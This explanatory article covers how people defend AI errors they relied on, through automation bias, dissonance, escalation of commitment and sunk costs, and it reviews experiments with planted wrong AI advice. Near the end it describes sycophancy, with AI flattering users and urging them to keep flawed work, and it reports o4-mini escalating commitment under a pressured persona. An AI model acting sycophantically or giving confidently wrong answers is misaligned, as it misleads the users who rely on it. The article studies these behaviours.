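# How People Rationalize AI Errors After Relying on Them

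## What counts as rationalizing an AI error

Rationalizing an AI error means defending an AI system's wrong answer, despite evidence against it, because one has already relied on it. Psychologists have studied the wider habit since the 1950s, most famously under the name of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with one's actions. The habit now also arises with large language models (LLMs), AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that are trained on text and answer in ordinary language. People put these systems' answers into reports, diagnoses and legal briefs under their own names, and some of those answers are wrong.

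Suppose an analyst has an hour to write a note on a company. She asks an LLM to summarize the company's annual report, finds the summary sensible and sends it to her manager. According to the summary, revenue grew by 12%. The next morning, a colleague writes that he thinks the figure is 8%.

Her case has three stages. She relied on the answer when she sent it, and she met evidence of error when her colleague wrote. The third stage is her response to that evidence, and only then can she rationalize the error. The stages are easy to confuse because a wrong figure in a document looks the same whether its author never checked it, checked it badly or refused to correct it.

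### Relying on the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of searching and judging for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. The idea came from aviation research, according to the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues formally define it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in the hiring study *Michael is better than Mehmet*.

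Two kinds of error follow from it. People make an error of commission when they act on the system's wrong advice, either without checking it or despite information that contradicts it. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system did not alert them. The analyst made an error of commission when she relied on the 12% figure. If the summary had left out a pending lawsuit and she had not thought to look for one, she would have made an error of omission. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, expected LLMs to lead doctors into both kinds of error. For instance, a doctor might start HIV drugs too early in a patient with fungal meningitis, or fail to ask about allergies.

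Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, measured the two errors with 80 students who flew a simulated aircraft through 100 events that each called for a button press. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and students who had it missed 2.44 of the six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always right and the aid was not. They also expected the aid to make some mistakes, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the actual figure was 94%. Still, students with the aid did better overall, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for those without it.

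Nobody in that experiment had to defend anything. Skitka ran further studies to find out whether students who made errors of commission had never looked at the gauge, or had looked and discounted it. People often fail to look because their attention is divided. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Discounting a gauge one has read is much closer to rationalization, though the student has not yet committed to anything at that point.

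Researchers who study LLMs more often use the term overreliance, which means accepting AI output that is wrong, and they measure it by how often people adopt incorrect answers. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling, since a person can distrust a tool and still use its answer to save time. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and chose again. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong, and only the second figure measures overreliance. Separating the two figures matters because some features of an answer raise both. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues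 (2025) ran an experiment with 308 people and found that adding an explanation made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers.

People can overrely on AI without being careless. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) illustrates overreliance with a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without asking whether it fits the patient's symptoms, and that doctor is plainly at fault. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* (Holm, Stanton and Bartlett, 2021) gives a harder hypothetical case, in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department consults a system that she believes to be more accurate than the average cardiologist. The system puts the chance of condition A at 76%, which is compatible with what she has seen, so she treats for A. The patient has a rarer condition for which that treatment is dangerous. She has overrelied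 because she accepted a wrong output. Yet if the system's percentages are sound, following it would be right for about three such patients in four, and Holm and colleagues argue that most doctors in her position are not negligent. Whether she overrelied is a separate question from how she responds when she learns of the error.

### Responding to the error

People respond in roughly four ways once someone has pointed out an error. The analyst can correct it by checking the annual report, changing the figure and telling everyone who received the note. She can defend or minimize it by arguing that 12% is right if counted another way, or that the difference does not affect her conclusion. She can blame the model, a confusing table or the manager who gave her only an hour, or she can stop using the tool.

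People mix these freely. Someone who shifts the blame has usually conceded the error, which someone who defends the answer has not. The experiment *Would I regret being different?* (2025) asked participants how they would justify themselves in the place of a new employee who had chosen between an AI and a human expert. A frequent answer was that they had overestimated the AI, or overestimated the expert. That admits a mistake and moves part of the fault elsewhere in the same breath. (The situation was imaginary, so the answers show which excuses come to mind more than which ones people use when their job is at stake.)

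Abandoning the tool, though it can look like the opposite of rationalizing, can be just as poor a reading of the evidence. People show algorithm aversion when they drop an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it does better than the alternative. If the analyst makes more mistakes by hand than the LLM does, her notes will get worse if she gives up the LLM over one bad figure.

So the type of response isn't enough to tell whether someone has rationalized. The colleague may have misread the report, in which case the analyst should defend her figure. Thinking of her reasons late doesn't mean she has rationalized either. Post-hoc justification means giving reasons for a choice after making it, whether or not those reasons produced it. People do this constantly, and in experiments on choice blindness they even give reasons for choices they never made. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical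 Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) hold that such reasoning is often permissible. They say it becomes rationalization when something that isn't evidence for a conclusion makes a person favor it and then skews how that person looks for reasons and weighs them. Their examples include an aversion to admitting wrongdoing and overcommitment to what one said yesterday, both of which fit the analyst fairly well.

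The psychologist Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, defines rationalization as acting and then inventing the beliefs and desires that would have made the act rational. He thinks this is useful on the whole, because instinct, habit and social norms often steer people well for reasons they have never put into words. An infant who pulls back from a ledge by instinct, and then concludes that heights are dangerous, has learned something true. Similarly, an analyst who reaches for a tool out of habit and infers that it must be reliable may be right, since the habit probably grew out of good results. A reply, *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020), objected that this is not the central case and that Cushman's account obscures some of the harm. For AI errors, where the harm is the main concern, a narrower definition is more useful. Under this definition, people rationalize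 when they give evidence against their earlier choice less weight than someone who had not made that choice would.

### When keeping faith in the AI is reasonable

The definition compares two people because there is no fixed amount of doubt that every objection deserves. Suppose that an AI is right 95% of the time. A checker looks over its answers and flags 90% of the wrong ones, but also flags 10% of the right ones by mistake. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and the checker flags 45 of them; 950 are right and the checker flags 95 of those. The chance that a flagged answer is wrong is therefore

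0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095) ≈ 0.32, or about 32%.

A user who hears of the flag and says "I still think it's right" will be correct about two times in three. She is defending the AI's answer against evidence, but not irrationally. Still, the flag has raised the chance of error from 5% to 32%, so if she can easily open the annual report, she should check it, whatever she expects to find.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If the AI is right only 70% of the time, the same flag means a 79% chance of error. If a second, equally accurate checker working independently also flags the 95% AI's answer, the chance of error rises from 32% to 81%. If the colleague sends the page of the annual report with 8% printed on it, the AI's good record hardly matters, because that kind of evidence is almost never misleading.

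A similar argument covers faith in the tool, as opposed to faith in the one answer. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, points out that beliefs rarely face evidence alone. Let h be the belief that the LLM is reliable for this work, and let a be the side assumption that the analyst uploaded the right year's report. A wrong figure shows that h and a are not both true. If it shows nothing more than that, her confidence in h should become

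P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h)),

where P(h) is her confidence in the tool beforehand and P(a|h) is how sure she was of the upload, given a reliable tool. Say she was 90% confident in the tool and only 50% sure of the upload. Her confidence in the tool should then drop to 82%. A colleague who started at 50% on both should drop to 33%. They have seen the same error and ended far apart, and Gershman's point is that the firmness of the more confident person here is ordinary inference, with no motivated reasoning in it.

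But the excuse must have been plausible before the error appeared. If the analyst was 90% sure that she had uploaded the right file, her confidence in the tool should fall from 90% to 47%, and starting to doubt the file afterwards does not justify raising it back to 82%. Hong (2025), in *When Rituals Fail*, applies the same model to rituals that people keep performing although they do not work, and adds that each failure people explain away should still weaken the belief a little. (Hong calls all such explaining-away "rationalization", reasonable or not, which is a broader definition than the one used above.) A user whose trust in a tool does not fall at all after repeated errors is therefore explaining away more than the model justifies.

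### The comparison test

In the checker example, anyone who knows the AI's record and the checker's should put the chance of an error at 32%, whether or not they have already used the answer. Suppose the analyst sent the answer to her manager yesterday, while a coworker read the same summary and heard the same objection but never used the answer. If he puts the chance at 32% and she puts it at 10%, the evidence cannot explain the difference. The test for rationalizing is therefore whether someone who relied on the answer judges the same evidence more leniently than someone who did not.

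Schwitzgebel and Ellis propose a similar test for a single person, asking whether she would still find her justification good enough without the preference behind it. In their example, Dana gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill and quickly persuades herself that the careless newspaper seller deserves the loss. She would have thought it plainly wrong if she had seen another customer keep the money. No one can observe the same analyst both with and without a stake in the figure, so a second person has to stand in for her.

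Schwitzgebel and Ellis also suggest taking the justification away. The analyst might say that 12% matched a press release, then learn that it did not. If she gives another reason and is just as confident, the press release was probably never the basis for her belief. They treat both checks as signs of rationalization, not proof, since a determined rationalizer will sometimes find reasons that would satisfy anyone. The comparison is therefore more trustworthy as an average over many people than as a judgment of one person.

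An experiment could apply the test directly by assigning reliance at random. Half of the participants would use an AI's answer in work they submit, and the other half would read the same answer in someone else's submission. Both groups would then see the same correction and estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. The assignment needs to be random because people who choose to use an AI probably already trusted it more, and under Gershman's formula higher trust alone produces a milder reaction to an error. The comparison group should not consist of people who rejected the AI's answer, since they would have their own choice to defend. Collecting the estimates privately and paying for accuracy would also help, because a person who defends a figure in front of a manager while knowing it is false is lying, which Schwitzgebel and Ellis do not count as rationalization. Experiments on escalation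 of commitment, in which people put more into a failing course because they chose it, used similar comparisons long before LLMs.

Researchers cannot apply the test in most experiments on overreliance, because the experiments end when the participant adopts or rejects the AI's answer, before any evidence of error arrives. Workplace observation, interviews and court records do cover the later stages, and sometimes preserve a person's defense word for word. But they usually lack a comparison person who has the same information and nothing to defend. They can show that someone stood by a wrong answer after seeing evidence against it, but usually not whether an uninvolved person would have judged that evidence differently.

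## Self-justification and escalation of commitment before AI

Older psychological research on cognitive dissonance and escalation of commitment bears on why people might defend an AI's mistakes. The best-known experiments in both fields are decades old, and larger recent ones have confirmed only part of what they seemed to show.

### Cognitive dissonance and its critics

In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, Leon Festinger argued that people try to relieve the discomfort they feel when their beliefs and actions conflict, often by changing their beliefs to fit what they have already done. For example, an analyst who thinks of herself as careful but has just sent out a wrong figure can't take it back, so she may decide that the figure was close enough.

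In the most famous test, which Festinger ran with James Carlsmith in 1959, students spent an hour on dull tasks and then told the next participant that the tasks were fun. Some students got $1 for saying so and others got $20. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those who got $20. Festinger's explanation was that $20 was enough to justify a lie but $1 was not, so the students who got $1 decided that it hadn't been much of a lie. Later experimenters mostly varied choice instead of money. They had students write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that the students were free to refuse or simply told them to write it. Students with no choice can attribute the essay to the experimenter's instructions, so they should feel less dissonance and change their opinions less.

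Daryl Bem objected in the 1960s that none of this requires discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people infer their attitudes from their own behavior, much as an outsider would. A student who praised a task for only $1 concludes that he must have liked it. Self-persuasion is a simpler possibility. Someone who spends five minutes thinking up arguments for a policy may find some of them convincing. The disagreement matters in practice because making mistakes less embarrassing should help people who defend an AI's error out of discomfort. It won't do much for people who defend the error because they have spent a morning writing arguments that rest on it.

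Another popular procedure had a statistical flaw. In free-choice experiments, participants rate some items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item usually goes up and the rejected one goes down, which looks like people justifying their choice. Chen and Risen pointed out in 2010 that this would happen even if nobody's preferences changed, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose that 100 people each rate two posters at 6 out of 10, but half of them actually like poster A at 6.5 and poster B at 5.5, and the other half feel the reverse. If everyone picks the poster they prefer and the errors in the second ratings average out, the chosen posters will average 6.5 and the rejected ones 5.5. This one-point gap reflects preferences that people already had before they chose.

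Chen and Risen added a control group that rated everything twice before choosing. Its ratings also showed a gap, which the choice could not have caused. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues found that later experiments with this kind of control still show some real change on average, so the flaw weakens the older evidence but does not rule out the effect. Studies of AI errors face the same problem if they do not assign reliance at random.

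*Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a planned study of cultural differences, turned to data from an essay experiment partly because of concerns about the free-choice procedure. For that experiment, by far the largest test of dissonance so far, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) recruited 4,898 students through 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They reported it in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. They modeled the procedure on a 1983 study that found a very large effect with only 10 people in each condition. In most laboratories, the essay was about raising tuition fees. One group argued for the increase after being reminded that they could refuse, a second group was told to argue for it, and a third, also free to refuse, wrote about other policies the university might consider.

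The reminder made students feel freer to decline (6.5 on a nine-point scale, compared with 4.4 without it). But it made no difference to their support for the increase, which averaged 2.60 out of 9 with the reminder and 2.66 without it. Students who had written about something else averaged 2.14, so arguing for the increase raised support by about half a point.

The evidence is mixed on which theory explains the half-point change. Students who argued against their own view reported more discomfort and much more inner conflict than the others, which Bem's account does not explain. But among students who were free to refuse, those who felt worst ended up the least favorable to the increase. If discomfort were driving the change, we would expect the opposite. Vaidis and colleagues warn against reading too much into this, since they had not designed the study to trace the role of feelings, and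 they could not rule out self-persuasion.

Critics replied that the students who simply got instructions may still have felt free enough to experience dissonance, because their average rating of perceived freedom was close to the middle of the scale. In *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024), members of the replication team concede that this is possible and that one failed procedure does not refute the theory. They also point out that nine earlier studies with even higher perceived freedom in the equivalent group were still reported as support for the theory. Most of the earlier studies they list had fewer than 25 people per condition.

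The largest experiment suggests that arguing for a position moves people slightly toward it, whether or not they chose to argue for it. An analyst who writes a note based on a wrong figure is doing something similar. The experiment does not support the classic view, which predicts that an employee whose manager makes her use an LLM should defend its errors less than a colleague who chose to use it, because she has an excuse.

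### Staw's investment experiment

Barry Staw applied the idea to business decisions in 1976. He had about 240 business students play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. Half studied the company's figures and chose which of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products, should get $10 million for research. The other half read that a predecessor had made the choice. Everyone then saw five more years of results. Half of each group saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other declined, and the rest saw the reverse. The students then divided another $20 million between the two divisions as they liked.

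Students who had picked a division themselves and then seen it do badly gave it about $13 million on average, compared with roughly $8 million to $9.5 million in the other three conditions. The design is close to the comparison test for rationalization, since people with and without a stake in the choice see the same bad results.

Staw's two groups may have differed in more than responsibility, because only some of the students chose their division. Those who picked Consumer Products presumably thought it had better prospects, while those who inherited the choice may not have. This is the same problem Chen and Risen described. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues raised it in 2009, and in their two studies the effect of responsibility disappeared once they accounted for people's initial preferences.

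Replications have had mixed results. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to Polish speakers and analyzed 365 responses. They found no escalation, and participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. Staw had asked the students who chose a division to write a short justification, but Białek and colleagues left this out, partly because writing reasons also helps people remember the material. If writing reasons is itself what commits people, as the tuition essays suggest, leaving out the justification could have reduced escalation. They also had no attention checks, so they had to screen out careless participants by response time.

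FORRT's record for Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists a failed replication and a 2022 replication with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. Older attempts also had mixed results. One found escalation in simulated management decisions, another found none in a marketing task, and a third found it among German but not Chinese participants. Escalation probably happens under some conditions, but Staw's $13 million figure is not a reliable measure of how strong it usually is.

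### When carrying on is a mistake

Carrying on with a flawed project is only a mistake if something else would be better. Suppose that an analyst has put 40 hours into an analysis that an LLM largely wrote, and then learns that it has a serious flaw. A sound analysis would be worth 20 hours of her time. Repairing the draft would take 10 hours and has a 30% chance of producing one. Starting again would take 15 hours and has a 90% chance. The expected values, in hours, are

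repair: 0.3 × 20 − 10 = −4

restart: 0.9 × 20 − 15 = +3

Dropping the project is worth 0, so she should restart. The 40 hours are a sunk cost, which no choice can now recover. Subtracting them from every option gives −44, −37 and −40, and restarting is still best. What she learned in those hours and any clean data she has left can matter, but only by making the remaining work quicker or more likely to succeed. The estimates of 10 hours, 15 hours, 30% and 90% should already allow for that.

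Few people would explicitly count the 40 hours already spent on the draft when comparing the options. Those hours are more likely to affect the decision by raising the analyst's 30% estimate of the chance that the repair will work. If she persuades herself that the chance is 70%, the value of repairing rises to +4 and exceeds that of starting again. The two options are equal at 65%. A coworker who had the same information but had spent no time on the draft might still estimate 30%, and the comparison test would detect that difference. A researcher who saw only the analyst's decision to repair could not tell whether her estimate was biased.

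### Why people persist

Theorists have offered several explanations for why someone in her position would go on repairing. These explanations usually predict the same behavior, so experimenters have to look for situations in which their predictions differ.

| Explanation | Why she keeps repairing | What should weaken the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Starting again would mean admitting that she chose badly | Someone else made the original choice |
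| Loss framing | Repair is a gamble that might wipe out a loss | The same outcomes look like gains |
| Sunk cost | She doesn't want to waste 40 hours | She has spent less on the draft |
| Saving face | Other people would see her back down | Nobody is watching |
| Prior preference | She thought this approach was better from the start | She had no particular liking for it |

Staw favored self-justification, and Joel Brockner's experiments in the 1980s tied persistence to feedback that threatens a person's view of herself. Glen Whyte argued in 1986 that prospect theory could explain persistence without self-justification. That theory, published by Kahneman and Tversky in 1979, holds that people avoid risks when they stand to gain and take them when they stand to lose. If the analyst sees the 40 hours she has spent as a loss, abandoning the draft makes the loss certain, while repairing it offers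 a chance to recover the time. She might take that chance no matter who chose the approach. In a 1992 review of the debate, Brockner kept self-justification as part of the explanation and allowed for other causes.

A 2012 meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Sleesman and colleagues found a small effect of prior preference, which they judged too small to explain the effect of responsibility. But they also found no more escalation in studies where people had actually made the first decision than in studies where they were only told they had. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, point out that this is also a problem for self-justification, since real responsibility should have a stronger effect than imaginary responsibility.

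Most of that research used hypothetical money. Doerflinger and colleagues instead paid people according to how well they played a simplified poker game against a computer. In their first experiment, at a German university, 51 people played 100 rounds, deciding at each stage whether to pay to see another card. In half of the rounds, the computer had made the early investments. With equal chances of losing, people were more likely to continue if they had made the earlier investments themselves, and the gap was wider when the hand was poor.

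The second experiment, with 49 people, is closer to reliance on AI. Sometimes the participant made the first investment, sometimes a computer "advisor" made it at random, and sometimes another computer advisor made it optimally, going by the odds. The participant always made the second decision. Quitting at that point left 100 points, while continuing paid 300 points for a win and nothing for a loss, so with a probability p of losing, continuing was the better bet when

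300 × (1 − p) > 100, or p < 2/3.

People continued least often after the random advisor's investments, more often after the optimal advisor's, and most often after their own. This held after controlling for whether each person had earlier said they would bet on that hand. The extra persistence cost people money on bad hands but helped them on good ones, because they tended to give up too early on hands the computer had started.

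A third experiment, online with 80 people, described the same payoffs as gains to some participants and as losses to others. People continued more often when the payoffs were described as losses, as Whyte's account predicts, and they still continued more often after their own decisions than after the computer's. Self-justification and loss framing therefore both seem to matter, along with preference. But responsibility had a smaller effect among people who saw losses, perhaps because they were already betting more on the hands that the computer had started.

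The adjustment for preference is imprecise because Doerflinger and colleagues asked only for a yes or no on each hand. Someone who then pays to play a hand has shown a stronger liking for it than a yes can record. People therefore probably felt better about the rounds they entered themselves, in ways the adjustment would miss. Randomly assigning the first decision would fix this, but a decision that someone else assigns is hardly one's own, which is why the problem has lasted so long. An experiment by Negrini and colleagues, also with real money, found no effect of responsibility. Doerflinger's team suggests that participants in that experiment knew too little about the costs and odds at the start to feel that the first decision was really theirs.

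In the poker game, people stuck less firmly to the decisions of the optimal machine advisor than to their own, so an analyst who inherits an AI's analysis may find it easier to drop than one she wrote. Someone who picks an AI's answer, edits it and puts her name on it might feel about it as she would about her own work, but the game did not test this because participants had no say in what the advisor did.

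Money and effort already spent might keep people committed to a choice even when responsibility for it does not. In a classic study, Arkes and Blumer (1985) gave discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theater season tickets and found that those buyers went to fewer plays. *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, 2025) notes that a higher price may also have made the plays seem better. Field experiments with water treatment, mosquito nets and tutorials found no sunk cost effect, but one in Ecuador found better attendance at schools where students had to pay for their uniforms.

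Their model offers a reason for the inconsistency. Let p be the price someone has already paid for a thing, t the time she then spends using it, f(t) the benefit and c(t) the cost of her time. She should choose t to maximize

f(t) − p − c(t),

and the best choice satisfies f′(t) = c′(t). The price drops out, just as the 40 hours did. Now suppose that she sets the price against the benefit in her mind, and that losses weigh on her more than gains. A higher price will then keep her going longer only if it makes the difference between feeling ahead and feeling behind. If she feels ahead anyway, as buyers with a discount may, a change in the price does nothing.

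Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this on 1,806 people who bought a ticket to a paid counting task, knowing that chance would set its price at $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50. Participants therefore could not infer anything about the task from the price they paid. Those with the most expensive ticket worked about 1.1 minutes longer than those with the cheapest, on a task that took 14 minutes on average. The effect was 0.09 standard deviations and narrowly missed statistical significance in the main analysis.

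On YouTube, the same researchers varied whether viewers had to wait 0, 5 or 10 seconds before they could skip an advertisement, across 11,328 videos. Viewers with the longest wait did not watch the videos for longer overall, and more of them left before the video began. Waiting or extra effort can drive people away before they have any reason to justify it by continuing, so making an AI tool more tedious to use would not necessarily make its users more attached to the results.

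The analyst's 40 hours are more like mental effort than like theater tickets. In *Throwing good effort after bad* (Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues, 2026), participants decided whether to do hard arithmetic problems to advance imaginary projects with a known chance of paying off. Some projects needed a second problem before they could succeed. Participants were much more willing to do a problem if they had already done one for the same project, both in the laboratory (36 people) and online (89 people). When the next problem was hard, they were also more willing to do it if the first one had been hard.

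Those effects are far larger than the one in the ticket experiment. Earlier studies of sunk effort had given inconsistent results, and Bogdanov and colleagues suggest this is because people chose between options that would each leave them with something, whereas abandoning a half-finished project leaves nothing to show for the effort. But participants in the Bogdanov experiments reached the second problem only if they agreed to the first. People who accept one hard problem probably don't mind hard problems, and the statistical analysis adjusted for each person's general willingness to invest, but not for a taste for difficulty. Time is also hard to separate from effort, as Bogdanov's team acknowledges. The experiments make it plausible that 40 hours of work would incline the analyst toward repair, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how strongly.

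The remaining explanation is that people may persist because others think better of them for it. *Staying the Course* (Dorison, Umphres and Lerner, 2021) described a chief executive who had finished 90% of a product when a competitor launched a better one. Readers thought she had more integrity if she spent the money to finish than if she cut her losses. In a second experiment, participants could send money to a partner who would decide how much of it to return. They entrusted 60% of their money to partners who had made a similar choice to carry on, and 47% to partners who had not. People who carried on did return about 15% more money than people who stopped. Umphres (2020) had found that observers also rated people who persisted as more competent, warm and confident. The pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment, so observers were not just rewarding boldness.

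An analyst who wants to look reliable may therefore hurt her reputation by starting again. In the 40-hour example, restarting is worth 7 hours more than repairing. If the harm to her reputation would matter more to her than those 7 hours, repairing the draft is the better option for her, though not for her employer, and choosing it would be a calculated decision rather than a biased one.

There is less evidence that reputation makes people persist. Dorison and colleagues told some decision-makers that their partner would see whether they had carried on, and told others that nobody would. Both groups were equally likely to carry on. The researchers suggest that people have absorbed how others would judge them and act on it even in private. That is possible, but it makes saving face hard to distinguish from self-justification. An executive who finishes a product is also in a somewhat different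 position from an analyst with a wrong figure, because observers may admire persistence with a struggling project and still think badly of someone who won't correct a mistake.

### Advisers who urge people to continue

In nearly all of these experiments, people decide alone, but someone with a flawed AI-written analysis can ask the AI whether it is worth saving. The nearest older parallel is *The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2015). Schultze and Schulz-Hardt note that experts in real projects often lean toward continuing, partly because some of them want to influence the decision. In their three experiments, people with a failing project invested more when experts recommended continuing and less when experts recommended withdrawing. A warning that the advice might be biased reduced its influence. Participants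 who knew for certain that the experts were trying to manipulate them also relied on the advice less, but still did not ignore it completely.

The finding is relevant to sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with or flatter their users at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model may encourage a user who has put 40 hours into a draft and clearly hopes to keep it. If people react to AI advice as they did to the experts' advice, a general warning that the model tends to please users would weaken the effect of that encouragement but not remove it. But an LLM may have no motive to mislead, and people may find it harder to discount advice when they cannot see why the adviser would be biased.

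Whether LLMs encourage escalation depends on how they are prompted. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran Staw's experiment on OpenAI's o4-mini. After bad results, the model gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million if it had made the first choice, and $5.18 million if it had not. This difference is small and runs in the opposite direction from the one Staw found in people. After good results, the model gave about $14 million either way. When it played a consultant, it supported none of 500 proposals to put more money into a division that had done badly.

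The model behaved very differently in the role of a finance executive who had championed one division for over 20 years. The prompt gave this executive stock options tied to the division, a divorce, and a child's tuition to pay for. The model gave the failing division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget. Barkett and colleagues call this escalation, but the stock options alone give such an executive a selfish reason to favor the division. They also compared the result with an even split, not with the same prompt without the personal details, so they cannot tell which detail mattered.

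The reported escalation rates were also high when two copies of the model discussed the decision, at 99% if the two were equals and 46% if one was in charge. These figures need caution because the paper's averages are inconsistent. The average share of money for one division is 0.46 in one group and 0.99 in the other, which should give about 0.73 overall, but the reported overall average is 0.49. The group averages look like the escalation rates copied into the wrong column. All the results also come from one model, which newer ones have long since surpassed.

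None of these experiments asked people to decide whether to keep work that an AI had done for them. The poker players took over bets a machine had made, the investors in the 2015 study took advice from experts, and o4-mini was tested only on its own simulated decisions. Still, the difference between o4-mini's responses as a neutral consultant and as an executive under pressure suggests that when the analyst asks an LLM whether to repair the draft, she should describe the flaw and the remaining work, but not whose draft it is or how long she has spent on it.

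## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong answers

Researchers have run many experiments in which they give people deliberately wrong advice from an AI. These experiments cover the first stage of the analyst's case, in which she relies on the 12% figure. Some also record how sure people are of a wrong answer before anyone questions it.

Researchers usually choose questions with known answers, plant errors in the AI's advice on some of them, and compare the participants' accuracy and confidence with those of a second group. That group may have no AI or an AI without planted errors, and the choice affects what the result means. Suppose people get 30% of questions right with wrong advice, 45% with no advice and 70% with correct advice. Wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with working alone. A researcher who compares wrong advice only with correct advice will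 find a gap of 40 points, but 25 of those points come from the benefit of correct advice.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first 10 were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, so these gaps combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones.

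Experience may protect people better on other tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. But each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so a modest effect on the very experienced readers could have gone undetected.

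The source of the advice may matter less than one would expect. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Some of what researchers call automation bias is probably how people respond to advice from any source when they are unsure.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people seven puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

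Participants with AI access could open a chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the model randomly give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could ignore the chat or reject its answer.

The first experiment involved 359 people in a university laboratory. Those with access to an AI chat opened it on just over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they gave the AI's answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access solved 71.0% of the puzzles on which the AI was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. Both figures include puzzles for which they never opened the chat.

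The 79.8% figure is easy to misread. The AI's wrong answer was the one that people tend to reach by themselves, and the group without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong anyway. Many people who followed the AI into an error would have made the same error without it. Access to a wrong AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all puzzles. If the chat made no difference when it stayed closed, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people opened it, and the loss on those puzzles was

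14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points.

Out of every 100 times someone opened the chat and found a wrong answer, they adopted it about 80 times, including roughly 27 times when they would otherwise have solved the puzzle.

Average confidence was 77% with AI access and 65% without it. The AI group solved about 51% of the puzzles overall and the other group 46%, so an improvement of 5 or 6 points justified only part of the 12-point difference in confidence. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the AI were not significantly less confident than people who got fewer.

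Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Across all their experiments, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer adopted it 73.2% of the time, and the researchers count every such case as surrender. But they did not observe how much people scrutinized the answers, so their data can't distinguish someone who worked through the AI's explanation and found it convincing from someone who copied the number. There is indirect evidence that scrutiny mattered, since people who did better on a short intelligence test followed wrong answers less often in the first experiment, and people who said they trusted AI followed them more often.

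The second experiment gave half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit reduced accuracy on a puzzle without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it hardly changed how often people followed the AI's wrong answers (74.6% without the limit, 72.3% with it). Hurried participants who used the chat at least twice solved 71% of the puzzles when the AI was right and 12% when it was wrong.

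The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw in the chat, compared with 20.0% for the other half. They also accepted slightly more of the right answers, so they had not simply become more suspicious of the AI. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each group solved.

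| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| AI gives the right answer | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| AI gives the wrong answer | 30.7% | 45.5% |

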